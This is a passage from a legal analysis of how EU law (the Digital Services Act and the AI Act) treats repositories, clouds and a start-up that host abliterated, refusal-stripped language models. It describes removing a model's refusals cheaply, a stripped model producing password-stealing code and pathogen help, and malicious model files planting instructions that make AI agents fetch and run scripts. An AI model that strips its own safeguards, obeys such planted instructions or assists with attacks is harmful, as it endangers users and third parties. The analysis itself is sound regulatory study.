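While the Act was still a draft, Gorwa and Veale considered whether a model repository could instead be a distributor. They expected that treating marketplaces as distributors would conflict with the EU's rules on liability for user uploads. The final text avoids much of that conflict because its distributor role does not cover models, and Article 2(5) leaves the liability rules in Chapter II of the Digital Services Act unaffected.

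### How knowledge counts under the DSA

A repository's knowledge does matter under the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The Act applies to services that store information at a user's request, and a model file counts as information. Hugging Face accepts that the Act applies to it. Under its policy, EU users may take a moderation dispute to a certified settlement body "in accordance with the Digital Services Act", according to ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026).

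Article 6 exempts a host from liability for what its users store, as long as the host has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once a host has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it acts expeditiously to remove the content or disable access to it. The article does not specify a deadline in hours or days.

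A host that loses the exemption is not automatically liable. A claimant or prosecutor must still show that the host is liable under another rule, such as national law on damages or on assisting a crime. Article 6 therefore gives a host a strong reason to remove illegal content but does not directly require it to. A court or authority can order removal under national or other EU law, and the exemption is no defence against such an order.

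The exemption also depends on the host's conduct, a condition that the chapter *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces to two Court of Justice judgments on an older directive, whose hosting rule Article 6 largely repeats. In *Google France* (2010), which concerned advertisements triggered by other companies' trade marks, the Court asked whether the host's role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive. Charging for the service did not make Google's role active. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it optimises the presentation of sellers' offers or promotes them. Even a neutral marketplace loses its exemption from liability for damages if it ignores facts from which a diligent business would have recognised an illegal offer.

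*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) is the most useful of these judgments for a repository. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file host Cyando over books. In both cases users had uploaded the works without permission. The Court held that a platform does not take an active role merely by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search function or recommending videos. It also held that an operator's knowledge must concern specific illegal content, and that a general awareness of illegal uploads on the service is not enough.

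Hugging Face is therefore unlikely to lose the exemption because of its search box and tags, even though they make abliterated models easy to find. It might lose the exemption if its staff published an article promoting a particular model. Knowing that the platform hosts thousands of abliterated models, some of which may be illegal, is not specific knowledge about any of them.

Such a rule could leave a host that looks for and finds illegal content worse off than one that never looked. Under Article 7, therefore, a host does not lose the exemption solely because it investigates voluntarily, diligently and in good faith. Hugging Face, or Nvidia as a future owner, could test the models in the catalogue without giving up its protection. But if a test turns up illegal content, the host knows about it and must act.

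Article 8 bars authorities from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store or to search actively for signs of illegality. Requiring Hugging Face to test three million models for missing safeguards would conflict with this ban.

Article 16 provides the usual route to knowledge. Every host must offer an easy electronic way for anyone to report specific content as illegal. The host has to make it easy for the sender to give:

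- a substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, such as a web address
- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of certain sexual offences against children
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the report is accurate and complete

Such a notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination", a phrase the DSA took from *YouTube and Cyando*. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that users also report alleged AI Act violations in the discussion threads attached to Hugging Face repositories. Such a complaint can make the host aware of the alleged violation if its staff read it and it is precise enough, but it gives less certainty than a notice through the official form.

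A host that neglects its notice system can face a fine even if the content turns out to be legal. The Commission can fine the very largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026). National regulators enforce the law against smaller platforms, with the same ceiling on fines.

The Commission can designate a platform as very large only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once designated, the platform must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public security. This duty extends beyond illegal content, so it could cover a lawful but dangerous model. Gorwa and Veale judged in 2023 that Hugging Face was probably well below the threshold. Huang now puts its users at more than 18 million worldwide. The legal count also includes visitors without an account, so Huang's figure is not directly comparable with the threshold, but Hugging Face still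 seems unlikely to qualify.

### Can a model be illegal content?

Article 6 of the DSA applies only if the content is illegal. Article 3(h) defines illegal content as information that "in itself or in relation to an activity" does not comply with EU law or the law of a member state. No EU law forbids a model merely because it answers harmful requests. Whether an abliterated model can still be illegal content depends on how broadly "in relation to an activity" is read.

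On a narrow reading, a model file is illegal only if some law prohibits the file itself or its distribution. What a later user might do with the file is that user's responsibility. The preamble to the DSA supports this with the example of an eyewitness video of a crime, which is not illegal content merely because it shows an illegal act. The European Parliament's summary of the law describes its basic principle as making what is illegal offline illegal online. If someone may lawfully hand over an abliterated model on a memory stick, a repository should be able to offer the same file.

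Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3,273,389 public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the victim's computer. The other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents fetch and run a script from the internet. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). These files attack the person who downloads them, so a host can easily recognise them as illegal. This is harder with a model that would write a trojan on request, because the model itself contains no trojan and its user may never ask for one.

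On a broad reading, the file can take its illegality from the activity around it. There are at least three ways to argue this.

One option is to rely on Directive 2013/40/EU and its rule against distributing attack programs. Someone who strips a model's refusals and advertises it for breaking into other people's computers might meet the rule's conditions on both design and intent. It is less certain that model weights count as a "program", since they are numbers that other software has to run.

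Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence to distribute programs whose purpose is to gain unauthorised access to data. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that this covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it with criminal use in mind and that intention is outwardly visible. Being suitable for such a crime is not enough. An abliterated model with a neutral description would therefore probably fall outside the offence, while one promoted on its page for robbing strangers would probably fall within it, even if the two files behaved identically.

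This makes the law fairly easy to evade, because an uploader can delete the incriminating sentence and upload the same file again. Audnai's two GLM-5.3 versions give some idea of how that could look. Hugging Face removed one and kept the other, and the most visible difference between them is the phrase "for offensive cyber".

Another argument is that a model can contain illegal material. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Gorwa and Veale cite research in which the open model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its own. They compare a model from which people can easily extract such material to a compressed file. If everybody knows how to unpack the file, the law should treat it like its contents, and a host that ignores a valid notice could be liable. The comparison is convincing for text that a model reproduces word for word after a simple request, but weaker for a model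 that only combines general knowledge into something dangerous. It also has little to do with abliteration, which adds no new material to the model, although it may make existing material easier to extract.

The most ambitious argument that such a model is illegal content relies on the AI Act itself. The DSA's preamble lists the sale of non-compliant products among illegal activities. If a provider has not published the required summary of its training data, one could argue that the model is on the market in breach of EU law and that the file is therefore illegal content. Article 3(h) of the DSA is broad enough to allow this. But a host would have to work out whether the model is general-purpose, who its provider is and whether a transitional period applies, which looks very much like a detailed legal examination. It would also be making decisions that the AI Act reserves for the Commission.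 The argument would also not cover most abliterated models, because their uploaders are not providers and so have no duty to publish the summary.

For a model that merely lacks safeguards, the narrow reading seems clearly better. Such a model breaks no identifiable rule, so calling it "illegal" under the broad reading would simply mean that it is "dangerous". The broad reading becomes persuasive when the uploader has made an unlawful purpose clear, or when a law prohibits the model's particular function, as the AI Act now does for some sexual image tools. The Court of Justice has not yet had to decide how Article 3(h) applies to a model.

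### Personal data as an exception

Data protection law may require more of a host. *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, concerned a Romanian online marketplace where someone had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

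The Court of Justice held that the marketplace was itself a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, so it shared responsibility for how and why the data were used. It should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked whether the advertiser was the person shown or had that person's explicit consent. It could not use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. The case concerned the older directive, but the DSA also leaves data protection law unaffected, so the same reasoning probably applies to Article 6.

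If *Russmedia* were applied to a repository, the host could have to check models before publication, whereas the DSA lets it wait for a notice. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model that readily outputs private facts about named people could therefore contain personal data.

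There are good reasons not to apply *Russmedia* in full to Hugging Face. The Court relied partly on the marketplace's terms, which allowed it to use and pass on the advertisements for its own purposes. Hugging Face's position would depend on its own terms and on what it does with uploaded models. Sensitive data are also much easier to spot in an advertisement than in billions of numerical weights. Finally, *Russmedia* concerns personal data, and a model can lack every safeguard against assisting cyberattacks without revealing any personal data. The judgment is a warning to repositories that host models built around identifiable people, but it does not create a general duty to screen for abliteration.

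### Two notices about the same kind of model

Suppose Hugging Face receives two notices through its official form, each linking to an abliterated model. The first adds only the sentence "this model refuses nothing". The second explains that the uploader has packaged the model with a script for guessing the passwords of strangers' email accounts. It quotes the linked page, where the uploader offers the package for getting into accounts "that aren't yours", and cites section 202c of the German Criminal Code.

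| Possible duty | "This model refuses nothing" | Password-guessing package |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt, decide with care and tell the sender the outcome (DSA Art. 16) | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the model or disable access (Art. 6) | No | Yes, promptly, to keep the exemption |
| Give the uploader reasons (Art. 17) | Only if Hugging Face restricts the model under its own policy | Yes |
| Inform the police or a court authority (Art. 18) | No | Only on suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety |
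| Inform the AI Office | No | No |
| Add safeguards to the model | No | No |

A notice complaining that a model refuses nothing does not give Hugging Face knowledge of illegal content, even if the uploader's own description confirms the complaint, because it identifies no law that the model breaks. Hugging Face must deal with the notice properly and may then leave the model up. It may also apply its content policy, put the files behind an access form or ask the uploader for a better description.

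A campaigner who sent the same sentence about all 6,500 models would have no more success. According to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA*, platforms must act against people who frequently send unfounded notices. Under the DSA, platforms must first warn these people, then stop processing their notices for a time.

The notice about the password package is different because it identifies an unlawful purpose, includes evidence of it and cites a law that prohibits it. A diligent host can check the quotation in a minute. If Hugging Face then does nothing, it can no longer rely on the exemption for that package, and a victim or prosecutor could try to hold it responsible under national law. An access form like the one on Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 would probably not be enough, since anyone who accepts the conditions still gets the files. Blocking access only where the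 package is illegal might be enough, because the DSA allows a host to disable access instead of deleting the content.

Many real notices would fall between these two. A sender might attach ransomware that a model wrote in a test and point out that the model's page advertises offensive security work. This would prove that the model can write ransomware but leave its purpose in doubt, since professional testers use similar tools with permission. Hugging Face would have to investigate and could ask the uploader for an explanation. If deciding whether the model was illegal still required a close reading of criminal law, the notice would not have given Hugging Face actual knowledge.

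Even a valid notice covers only the item it identifies. Hugging Face would not have to search the rest of its catalogue for similar packages, although the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019) that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies and, within limits, equivalent content. A notice to one host also does not give other hosts knowledge of the item. KIberblick found that Ollama, another service for downloading models, still offered an identical copy of one of the five malicious files after Hugging Face had disabled its own. Its Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

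## IONOS AI Model Hub: a cloud serving other firms' models through its own API

IONOS, a German cloud and web-hosting company, chooses which models to offer on its AI Model Hub, whereas Hugging Face stores whatever its users upload. IONOS runs the models in its own data centres in Germany, and customers use them through an API and pay by the token. The catalogue includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. IONOS advises customers who want a different model to rent one of its servers and install the model themselves.

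In *European Union AI Act*, IONOS classes the developers as the providers of the models under the Act, and itself as the provider of an AI system, the Hub, because it runs the models on its own infrastructure and offers them under its own name through its own API. It applies this to every model in the catalogue, "irrespective of whether we modify it". It classes the customer as a deployer, who also becomes a provider by building their own system.

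IONOS quantises some models, storing their weights with less numerical precision to make them cheaper to run. Quantisation takes far less than a third of the original training compute, so it does not make IONOS the provider of the model. IONOS publishes its own documentation and quality benchmarks for these versions. It links to each developer's model card but does not verify that the developer's documentation is complete. A customer who wants to know how reliably a model refuses harmful requests therefore depends largely on what the developer chose to publish.

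One visible result of the classification is IONOS's marking of the Hub's output. Article 50(2) of the Act requires the provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. IONOS gives 1 December 2026 as the start date for its marking. The Hub adds a statistical watermark to text as the model generates it, and images carry a watermark in the pixels and a signed record of origin. Customers cannot switch the marking off.

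Watermarking does not make an unconstrained model any safer. A phishing email would carry the same watermark as a recipe, and checking the watermark does not reveal which customer generated the text. The classification matters more because it also brings IONOS under the Act's rules for AI systems and could make IONOS responsible for a model that its developer has kept out of the EU.

### Is an endpoint a model or a system?

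The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. It defines general-purpose AI models but not AI models in general. Recital 97 gives a user interface as an example of what turns a model into a system, but whether an API is enough to do so is open to argument.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's, and that the OECD's later changes made the ambiguity worse. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system also has other components, including an interface for processing inputs and outputs.

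AI Model Hub is a system under that definition. Model weights cannot receive requests on their own, so IONOS adds the servers, the software that runs the model, and the API that receives requests and returns answers. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk also counts an interface as a system component when it explains why AI agents are usually systems.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which deal with Article 50, also support this reading. They give the example of a system provider whose business customers build its AI application into their own processes without needing extra components. A customer that calls IONOS's API from an existing program is in much the same position. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice*, by a lawyer at Bird & Bird, likewise treats an API that returns finished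 output as a usable system, and treats a company that only puts a thin interface in front of it as a deployer.

The main argument against IONOS's view is that Recital 97 and the Commission's 2025 Guidelines both list an API as a way of placing a *model* on the market, which would be odd if every API turned a model into a system. Recital 97 also refers to a *user* interface, which suggests a chat window more than a connection between two programs. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the system or had it developed, and a host that puts standard open-source software in front of someone else's weights has developed little.

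One act can place both a model and a system on the market, so the Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market is less of an obstacle than it looks. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* takes the view that offering a system in the EU, including through an API, can also place the underlying model on the market there. The Commission's list itself includes a model inside a chatbot, which is certainly a system.

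IONOS's reading also gives a sensible result for watermarks. A statistical text watermark has to be added while the model generates the text, which on a managed endpoint happens on the host's machines. If the endpoint counted only as a model, the duty to mark would fall on customers, who cannot intervene at that stage. For an endpoint that returns finished answers, IONOS probably has the better argument, though the Court of Justice has not decided the point.

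The Commission also says in its Article 50 guidelines that hosting services are not deployers if they only pass on AI-generated content made by others. This would protect a website where people post AI images, but not a cloud that runs the model generating them.

### How Amazon, Microsoft and Google describe their role

Academic work gives hosts little help in working out which role they have under the Act. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the main actors into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A host that offers a managed endpoint would have to count as an integrator, although it may do very little integration.

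Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* shows that in August 2026 the catalogue included models from Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers. The AWS Service Terms dated 1 October 2026 (archived by ConductAtlas, 2026) classify other companies' models as "Third-Party Content", and customers who use one accept the terms that apply to it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says customers are responsible for their inputs to Bedrock and the content they generate with it. To explain its approach to the AI Act, AWS points in *Building trust in AI* (2025) to a certified management system and to service cards that describe the intended uses and limits of its AI services.

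Microsoft's position varies with the model. Microsoft writes in *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act* that it is implementing the required disclosures "as an AI system provider". For the third-party models it sells through Microsoft Foundry, it promises customers only to make clear which disclosures are available. Microsoft writes in its technical documentation that it provides and manages the hosting infrastructure and API endpoint for these models, and that the licence governs the developer's accountability for the model and its outputs. IONOS relies on very similar facts to conclude that it is a system provider.

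Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* uses another description, "provider of AI tools, services, and components". This is close to the wording of Article 25(4), which requires suppliers to cooperate with companies building high-risk systems.

Foundry also sells models that Microsoft does not run. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft operates the OpenAI models on its cloud, while Anthropic operates Claude and sells it through Foundry as a marketplace offering. On IONOS's reasoning, Anthropic would then be the provider of both Claude and the system, and Microsoft would be closer to a shop. Microsoft's legal position can therefore differ between models in the same catalogue.

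Google's arrangement looks much like IONOS's. Google Cloud offers a curated list of partner models as a managed API, and customers send requests to Google's own endpoints. Google Cloud says it has a programme to align its products with the AI Act, and tools that let customers "tailor their own risk and safety posture".

Neither AWS nor Google seems to have published a classification of hosted third-party models as explicit as IONOS's. Labeling a model third-party content in a contract affects only the obligations between the cloud and its customer, while a company's role under Article 3(3) depends on what it does. If IONOS has classified itself correctly, much of what the three American clouds sell probably makes them system providers too.

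### What a system provider owes

Accepting the role of system provider brings these duties:

| Duty | When it applies to a managed endpoint | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, Art. 50(1) | If people interact directly with the system | Design the system so that they know they are dealing with AI |
| Marking, Art. 50(2) | Since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Mark generated content and make it detectable |
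| Prohibited practices, Art. 5 | Always | Do not offer the system for a banned practice, such as social scoring |
| High-risk requirements | Only if the system's intended purpose is high-risk, and not before 2 December 2027 | Manage risks, keep documentation and logs, and allow human oversight, among other things |

Article 50 concerns whether people can recognise AI and its output, and does not restrict what a model may say. A model that explains how to write ransomware can comply as long as the user knows it is a machine and the explanation is marked as AI-generated. The ransomware code itself would not need a mark, because the European Commission excludes source code from the marking duty, though IONOS marks code anyway.

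A cloud can leave the marking of AI-generated content to someone else. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company is adding watermarks to Claude's output, including when customers reach supported models through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. A system provider may rely on such a mark but must be able to show that the mark meets the legal standard. Developers of open-weight models often don't supply a mark, and the Commission only encourages them to. A cloud that serves a model without a mark has to add its own, as IONOS does.

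IONOS is less convincing when it lists disclosure under Article 50(1) among the customer's obligations "as a deployer", because Article 50(1) binds providers. A customer that builds its own chatbot on the Hub is the provider of that chatbot and must make the disclosure. At least on the analysis in Conventus Law, a customer that adds only a thin interface remains a deployer, and the duty would then stay with IONOS. IONOS could reasonably reply that its API is meant for programs, not for direct conversation with people, but that reply weakens the claim that the Hub is already a finished system.

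Article 5 prohibits particular practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm or inferring employees' emotions at work. A general-purpose endpoint does not break these rules merely because a customer could misuse it. However, the Commission's guidelines on the prohibited practices, which are not binding, expect providers of general-purpose systems to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against such misuse where it is foreseeable, and to forbid it in their terms of use. This is the closest thing to a general expectation of filters, but it covers only the practices in Article 5, so a filter could meet it and still let through every request for malware. The new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent is a special case because safeguards play a direct part in it.

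The high-risk duties depend on the purpose the provider intends for the system. IONOS offers the Hub for general use and tells customers to determine whether their own applications are high-risk. If a customer turns the service into a tool for sorting CVs, Article 25(1)(c) makes the customer the provider of the high-risk system. The customer must then manage the risks of using it in recruitment. Those risks might call for a filter, but the fact that the model answers questions about explosives would not itself create that need.

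If a cloud in IONOS's position learns that an ordinary catalogue model lacks safety constraints, it may therefore keep hosting it and does not have to notify anyone. It must mark the model's output, as it would for a model with safeguards. No duty in the table requires refusal training or a general content filter, and none starts when the cloud learns that safeguards are missing.

Unlike a mere host, the cloud has the right as a downstream provider to complain to the AI Office about a developer, under Article 89. It is also entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, though the open-source exemption removes this right for many open-weight models.

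The AI Office would usually not supervise IONOS, because other companies developed the models in its catalogue. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* assigns enforcement mainly to national market surveillance authorities, so one of these would check IONOS's marking and could seek a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission would supervise the developers. Two authorities would therefore oversee a weakly safeguarded model on the Hub, but neither could treat a missing filter as a breach in itself unless the model had systemic risk.

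### When the developer has excluded the EU

A cloud provider could take on much heavier duties if its managed endpoint served a model that the developer had kept out of the EU. The rule is in the 2025 Guidelines' section on models inside AI systems (paragraphs 57 to 59).

Paragraph 57 covers the ordinary case, in which a developer makes its model available to another company in the EU and that company builds the model into a system. The developer is the provider of the model, and the other company may be the provider of the system. This fits IONOS's account of its catalogue.

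Paragraph 58 covers a developer that supplies its model to another company outside the EU, which then sells a system containing the model in the EU. The European Commission treats the model as having reached the EU market with the system, so that nobody can avoid the model rules by making the handover elsewhere. Under paragraph 59, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including as part of a system. If it has, the company that built the system becomes the provider of both the system and the model. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes this as the consequence of disregarding the developer's prohibition.

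Paragraph 59 therefore applies to a managed endpoint only if the endpoint is an AI system. If IONOS is right that its Hub is an AI system, a cloud company like IONOS could become the provider of an excluded model just by adding the model to its catalogue.

The catalogue already shows how large such a model can be. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly:

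6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Meta did not exclude the EU when it released this model, so Meta is the provider. Because the model came out in 2024, Meta has until August 2027 to comply.

Now imagine that a laboratory in Toronto publishes a model with the same training compute, under a licence that forbids all distribution and use in the EU. Its safeguards are weak, and the laboratory reports this openly. A German cloud organised like IONOS overlooks the restriction and puts the model on its endpoint. If the endpoint is a system, the consequences under the Guidelines would be as follows:

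1. The cloud becomes the provider of the model, although it trained nothing.
2. The Act presumes systemic risk because of the model's compute, and the cloud has two weeks to notify the Commission.
3. The cloud can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but it cannot rely on its own filters for this. Under paragraph 40, mitigations do not remove a model from the category, though they do count towards the duty to reduce risk.
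4. The duties in Article 55 apply, so the cloud must evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks.
5. The duties in Article 53 apply as well, so the cloud must document how the laboratory trained the model and publish a summary of the training data.

The duty in Article 55 to reduce risks would make the missing safeguards a legal problem for the cloud provider. A provider would find it hard to show that it had reduced the risk if it knew its model helped with cyberattacks, ran the model on its own machines and screened nothing. Filters, identity checks and limits on access would be the obvious measures, since a cloud provider may not have the skill or money to retrain a model of that size.

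The cloud would find the documentation even harder, because it can test a model but cannot describe training data it has never seen. A laboratory that wanted nothing to do with the EU has little reason to help. In practice the cloud would probably have to withdraw the model. Hosting it would also breach the licence, which is reason enough for a careful company not to offer it.

The rule has weak points. Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops a model or has it developed, and the cloud did neither. Without the Commission's reading, the model would have no responsible provider in the EU, but a court might decide that only legislators can fill that gap. Paragraph 58 also describes a handover outside the EU, whereas a German cloud may download the weights in Frankfurt from a public repository. The rule's purpose suggests that it should still apply, because the laboratory did not offer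 the model for use in the EU.

Many restrictions are also not clear and unequivocal. Meta, for example, does not license Llama 4 to companies based in the EU, but it lets people there use products that contain it. This does not exclude use in the EU, so Meta probably remains the provider when an American cloud serves Llama 4 to European customers. The exclusion rule would not apply to GLM-5.3 either if that model has the same MIT licence as its predecessor.

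### A model the cloud chose itself

The DSA's hosting exemption covers only information that a user asks the host to store. IONOS selected Llama 3.1 405B for its own catalogue and sells access to it, rather than storing it at a user's request, so the exemption very probably does not cover the model.

The result would be different for a model that a customer supplies. Bedrock lets customers import customised versions of certain open models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen3. If a customer imports an abliterated version for its own use, AWS stores it at the customer's request and has a good claim to the exemption. AWS's claim would be weak if it had put the same file in the catalogue itself. A model's output is harder to classify, because the customer provides the question and the cloud's machines produce the answer.

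Lacking the exemption does not in itself make a cloud liable, and offering a model that merely lacks safeguards does not break any rule in the AI Act. Ordinary liability law is a more realistic concern. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and the manufacturer can be liable if a defect injures someone or damages their property. An injured person might argue that a chatbot service without basic safeguards is defective. That argument would be easier to make if the service had encouraged a vulnerable user to harm himself than if a criminal had used it to attack someone else's computer.

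### Filters and terms that clouds impose voluntarily

Cloud providers already take some measures that the AI Act does not require. On Bedrock, AWS may use automated tools to detect breaches of its own or the model developer's terms. If it finds apparent child sexual abuse material in images, it may block the requests and report them to the authorities. It can also ask customers to explain what they are doing, and suspend those who break the terms or do not answer.

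AWS goes further for some models, although not for those with the weakest safeguards. For most customers of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it stores all requests and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review those that a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it stores only the flagged traffic. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models from this storage and lists no such arrangement for models from Z.ai or DeepSeek. The closest monitoring therefore applies to models that their developers already restrict heavily, presumably because the developers insisted on it. Developers of open-weight models have less power to insist, since a cloud provider can download the weights and serve them without a special contract.

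Terms of use have a similar weakness when a cloud passes on the developer's policy, because they restrain customers only if that policy is strict. Microsoft, for example, sells xAI's Grok models subject to xAI's acceptable use policy, which xAI has the right to enforce. For a model under the MIT licence, such as GLM-5.2, the cloud's own terms are the only contractual limit on what a customer may do.

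Customers can also set up filters themselves. Bedrock Guardrails can screen requests and answers, and since November 2025 its standard version has been better at handling harmful requests involving code. That would be useful for a model like GLM-5.3, whose most dangerous ability is writing exploits. Microsoft sells a comparable product, Azure AI Content Safety. IONOS describes no content filter in its account of the AI Act, though it presents its API as a building block for customers' own controls.

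An optional filter mainly helps honest customers, such as a bank that does not want its chatbot to give advice on fraud. A customer who chose the model because it rarely refuses will leave the filter off. To restrain that customer, the cloud provider has to screen the traffic itself and make the filter compulsory, which costs money and is hard to reconcile with a promise not to look at customers' data. AWS's arrangement for Claude Fable shows that a large cloud provider can do this when it has a commercial reason to.

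## Abliteration AI: a stripped model sold from rented servers

IONOS knows which models it serves because it chose them, but a company that only rents out servers may not know that an unconstrained model is running on them. This is probably true of whoever hosts Abliteration AI, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that sells access to models without refusals.

Abliteration AI launched Abliterated Large v2, its version of GLM-5.3, on 31 August 2026, three days after Z.ai published the original weights. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the start-up removed the model's refusals by orthogonalisation, a form of abliteration. The company says it changed nothing else, so the model reasons and codes as well as the original. Customers use it in a browser or through an API, and cannot download the altered weights.

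Abliteration AI's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, addresses red teams (security testers who attack a system with its owner's permission), moderation departments, machine learning researchers and defence contractors. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company sees strong early demand for testing the AI agents that banks and other large businesses use, for instance to check whether an outsider can get an agent to take unauthorised actions.

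In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder named Devon argues that defenders have to model bad actors to move quickly. A model that refuses to write an attack is of little use for this work, so the case for the service is a serious one. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Some security firms find such tools valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

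A spokesperson told Wright that the service's models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. But when TechCrunch tested the service, the model complied with requests for code that steals passwords from the Chrome browser and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen, according to Wright's *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (2026). The cheaper version, an altered DeepSeek model, went on sale on 23 October, the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites.

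### Whose servers run the model

Abliteration AI does not name its hosts. On its *Trust Center* page, it names Stripe as its payment processor but describes its hosting only as "major cloud providers". The page dates from January 2026, seven months before the GLM-5.3 version, so the arrangement may have changed since.

The company almost certainly needs data-centre hardware from a supplier. Vonk points out that GLM-5.3 is far too big for a laptop, with weights that span 141 files. At one byte for each of its 753 billion parameters, the weights alone take up about 753 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least ten of them just to hold the weights.

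Orrevan is probably reselling Abliteration AI's models, because the names of the models it offers match so closely. Its service *Private Intelligence*, available in German and English, is advertised on its home page as "hosted in Frankfurt". It offers ten "uncensored" and "abliterated" models at prices that include VAT. Abliterated Large V2, for example, costs $4.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

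However, the Frankfurt claim covers only Orrevan's own servers and database. On the same page, Orrevan explains that it sends each request directly to the chosen model's provider, which may be outside the EU. Its Frankfurt host therefore stores the website, customer accounts and encrypted conversations, but apparently not the models. There is no good public evidence that anyone runs the stripped GLM-5.3 commercially on servers in the EU, though nothing technical prevents it.

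### The one-third test in numbers

Abliteration AI says that it altered GLM-5.3, which makes it the downstream modifier. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model.

The best figures for the cost of such work come from Anthropic's researchers, who removed the refusals from the same model. According to Vonk, they used about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours on a single processor), costing roughly $4,400. In a footnote to their report, they estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Both figures work out to $2 per GPU-hour.

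Converting hours into FLOP requires an assumption about the processor. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission takes an H100 with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, running at half that speed on average. On the same assumptions, the experienced team would use:

600 × 3,600 seconds × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A third of the estimated training compute for GLM-5.3 is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap looks like this:

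| Effort | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Compute | Shortfall against the one-third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced team | 600 | $1,200 | 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP | About 2,100 times, or 3.3 orders of magnitude |
| Anthropic's own removal | 2,200 | $4,400 | 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP | About 580 times, or 2.8 orders of magnitude |
| Enough to meet the test | 1.3 million | $2.6 million | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | None |

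A newer processor might do several times as much work per hour, but the gap would still be large. It is probably larger than the table suggests, because for a model without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, whereas a bill for GPU-hours may also cover failed attempts and tests of the result. That may be why these figures are more than a hundred times higher than the estimate for the abliterated models on Hugging Face, which covered only the processing of 100 million tokens.

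Smaller models take even less work to strip. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used the tool Heretic to remove the safety constraints from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Even an H100 at full speed would perform only about 6 × 10^17 operations in that time.

The substitute threshold, for modifiers who cannot estimate the original compute, is much lower. Reaching it would cost about $37,000 on the assumptions above, and Anthropic's own removal used only about an eighth or a ninth of the compute required. An inefficient modifier with a large budget could conceivably cross it. But Abliteration AI, like any outsider, can estimate the compute for GLM-5.3 from published figures, so the higher threshold applies.

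### Can the principle prevail where the test fails?

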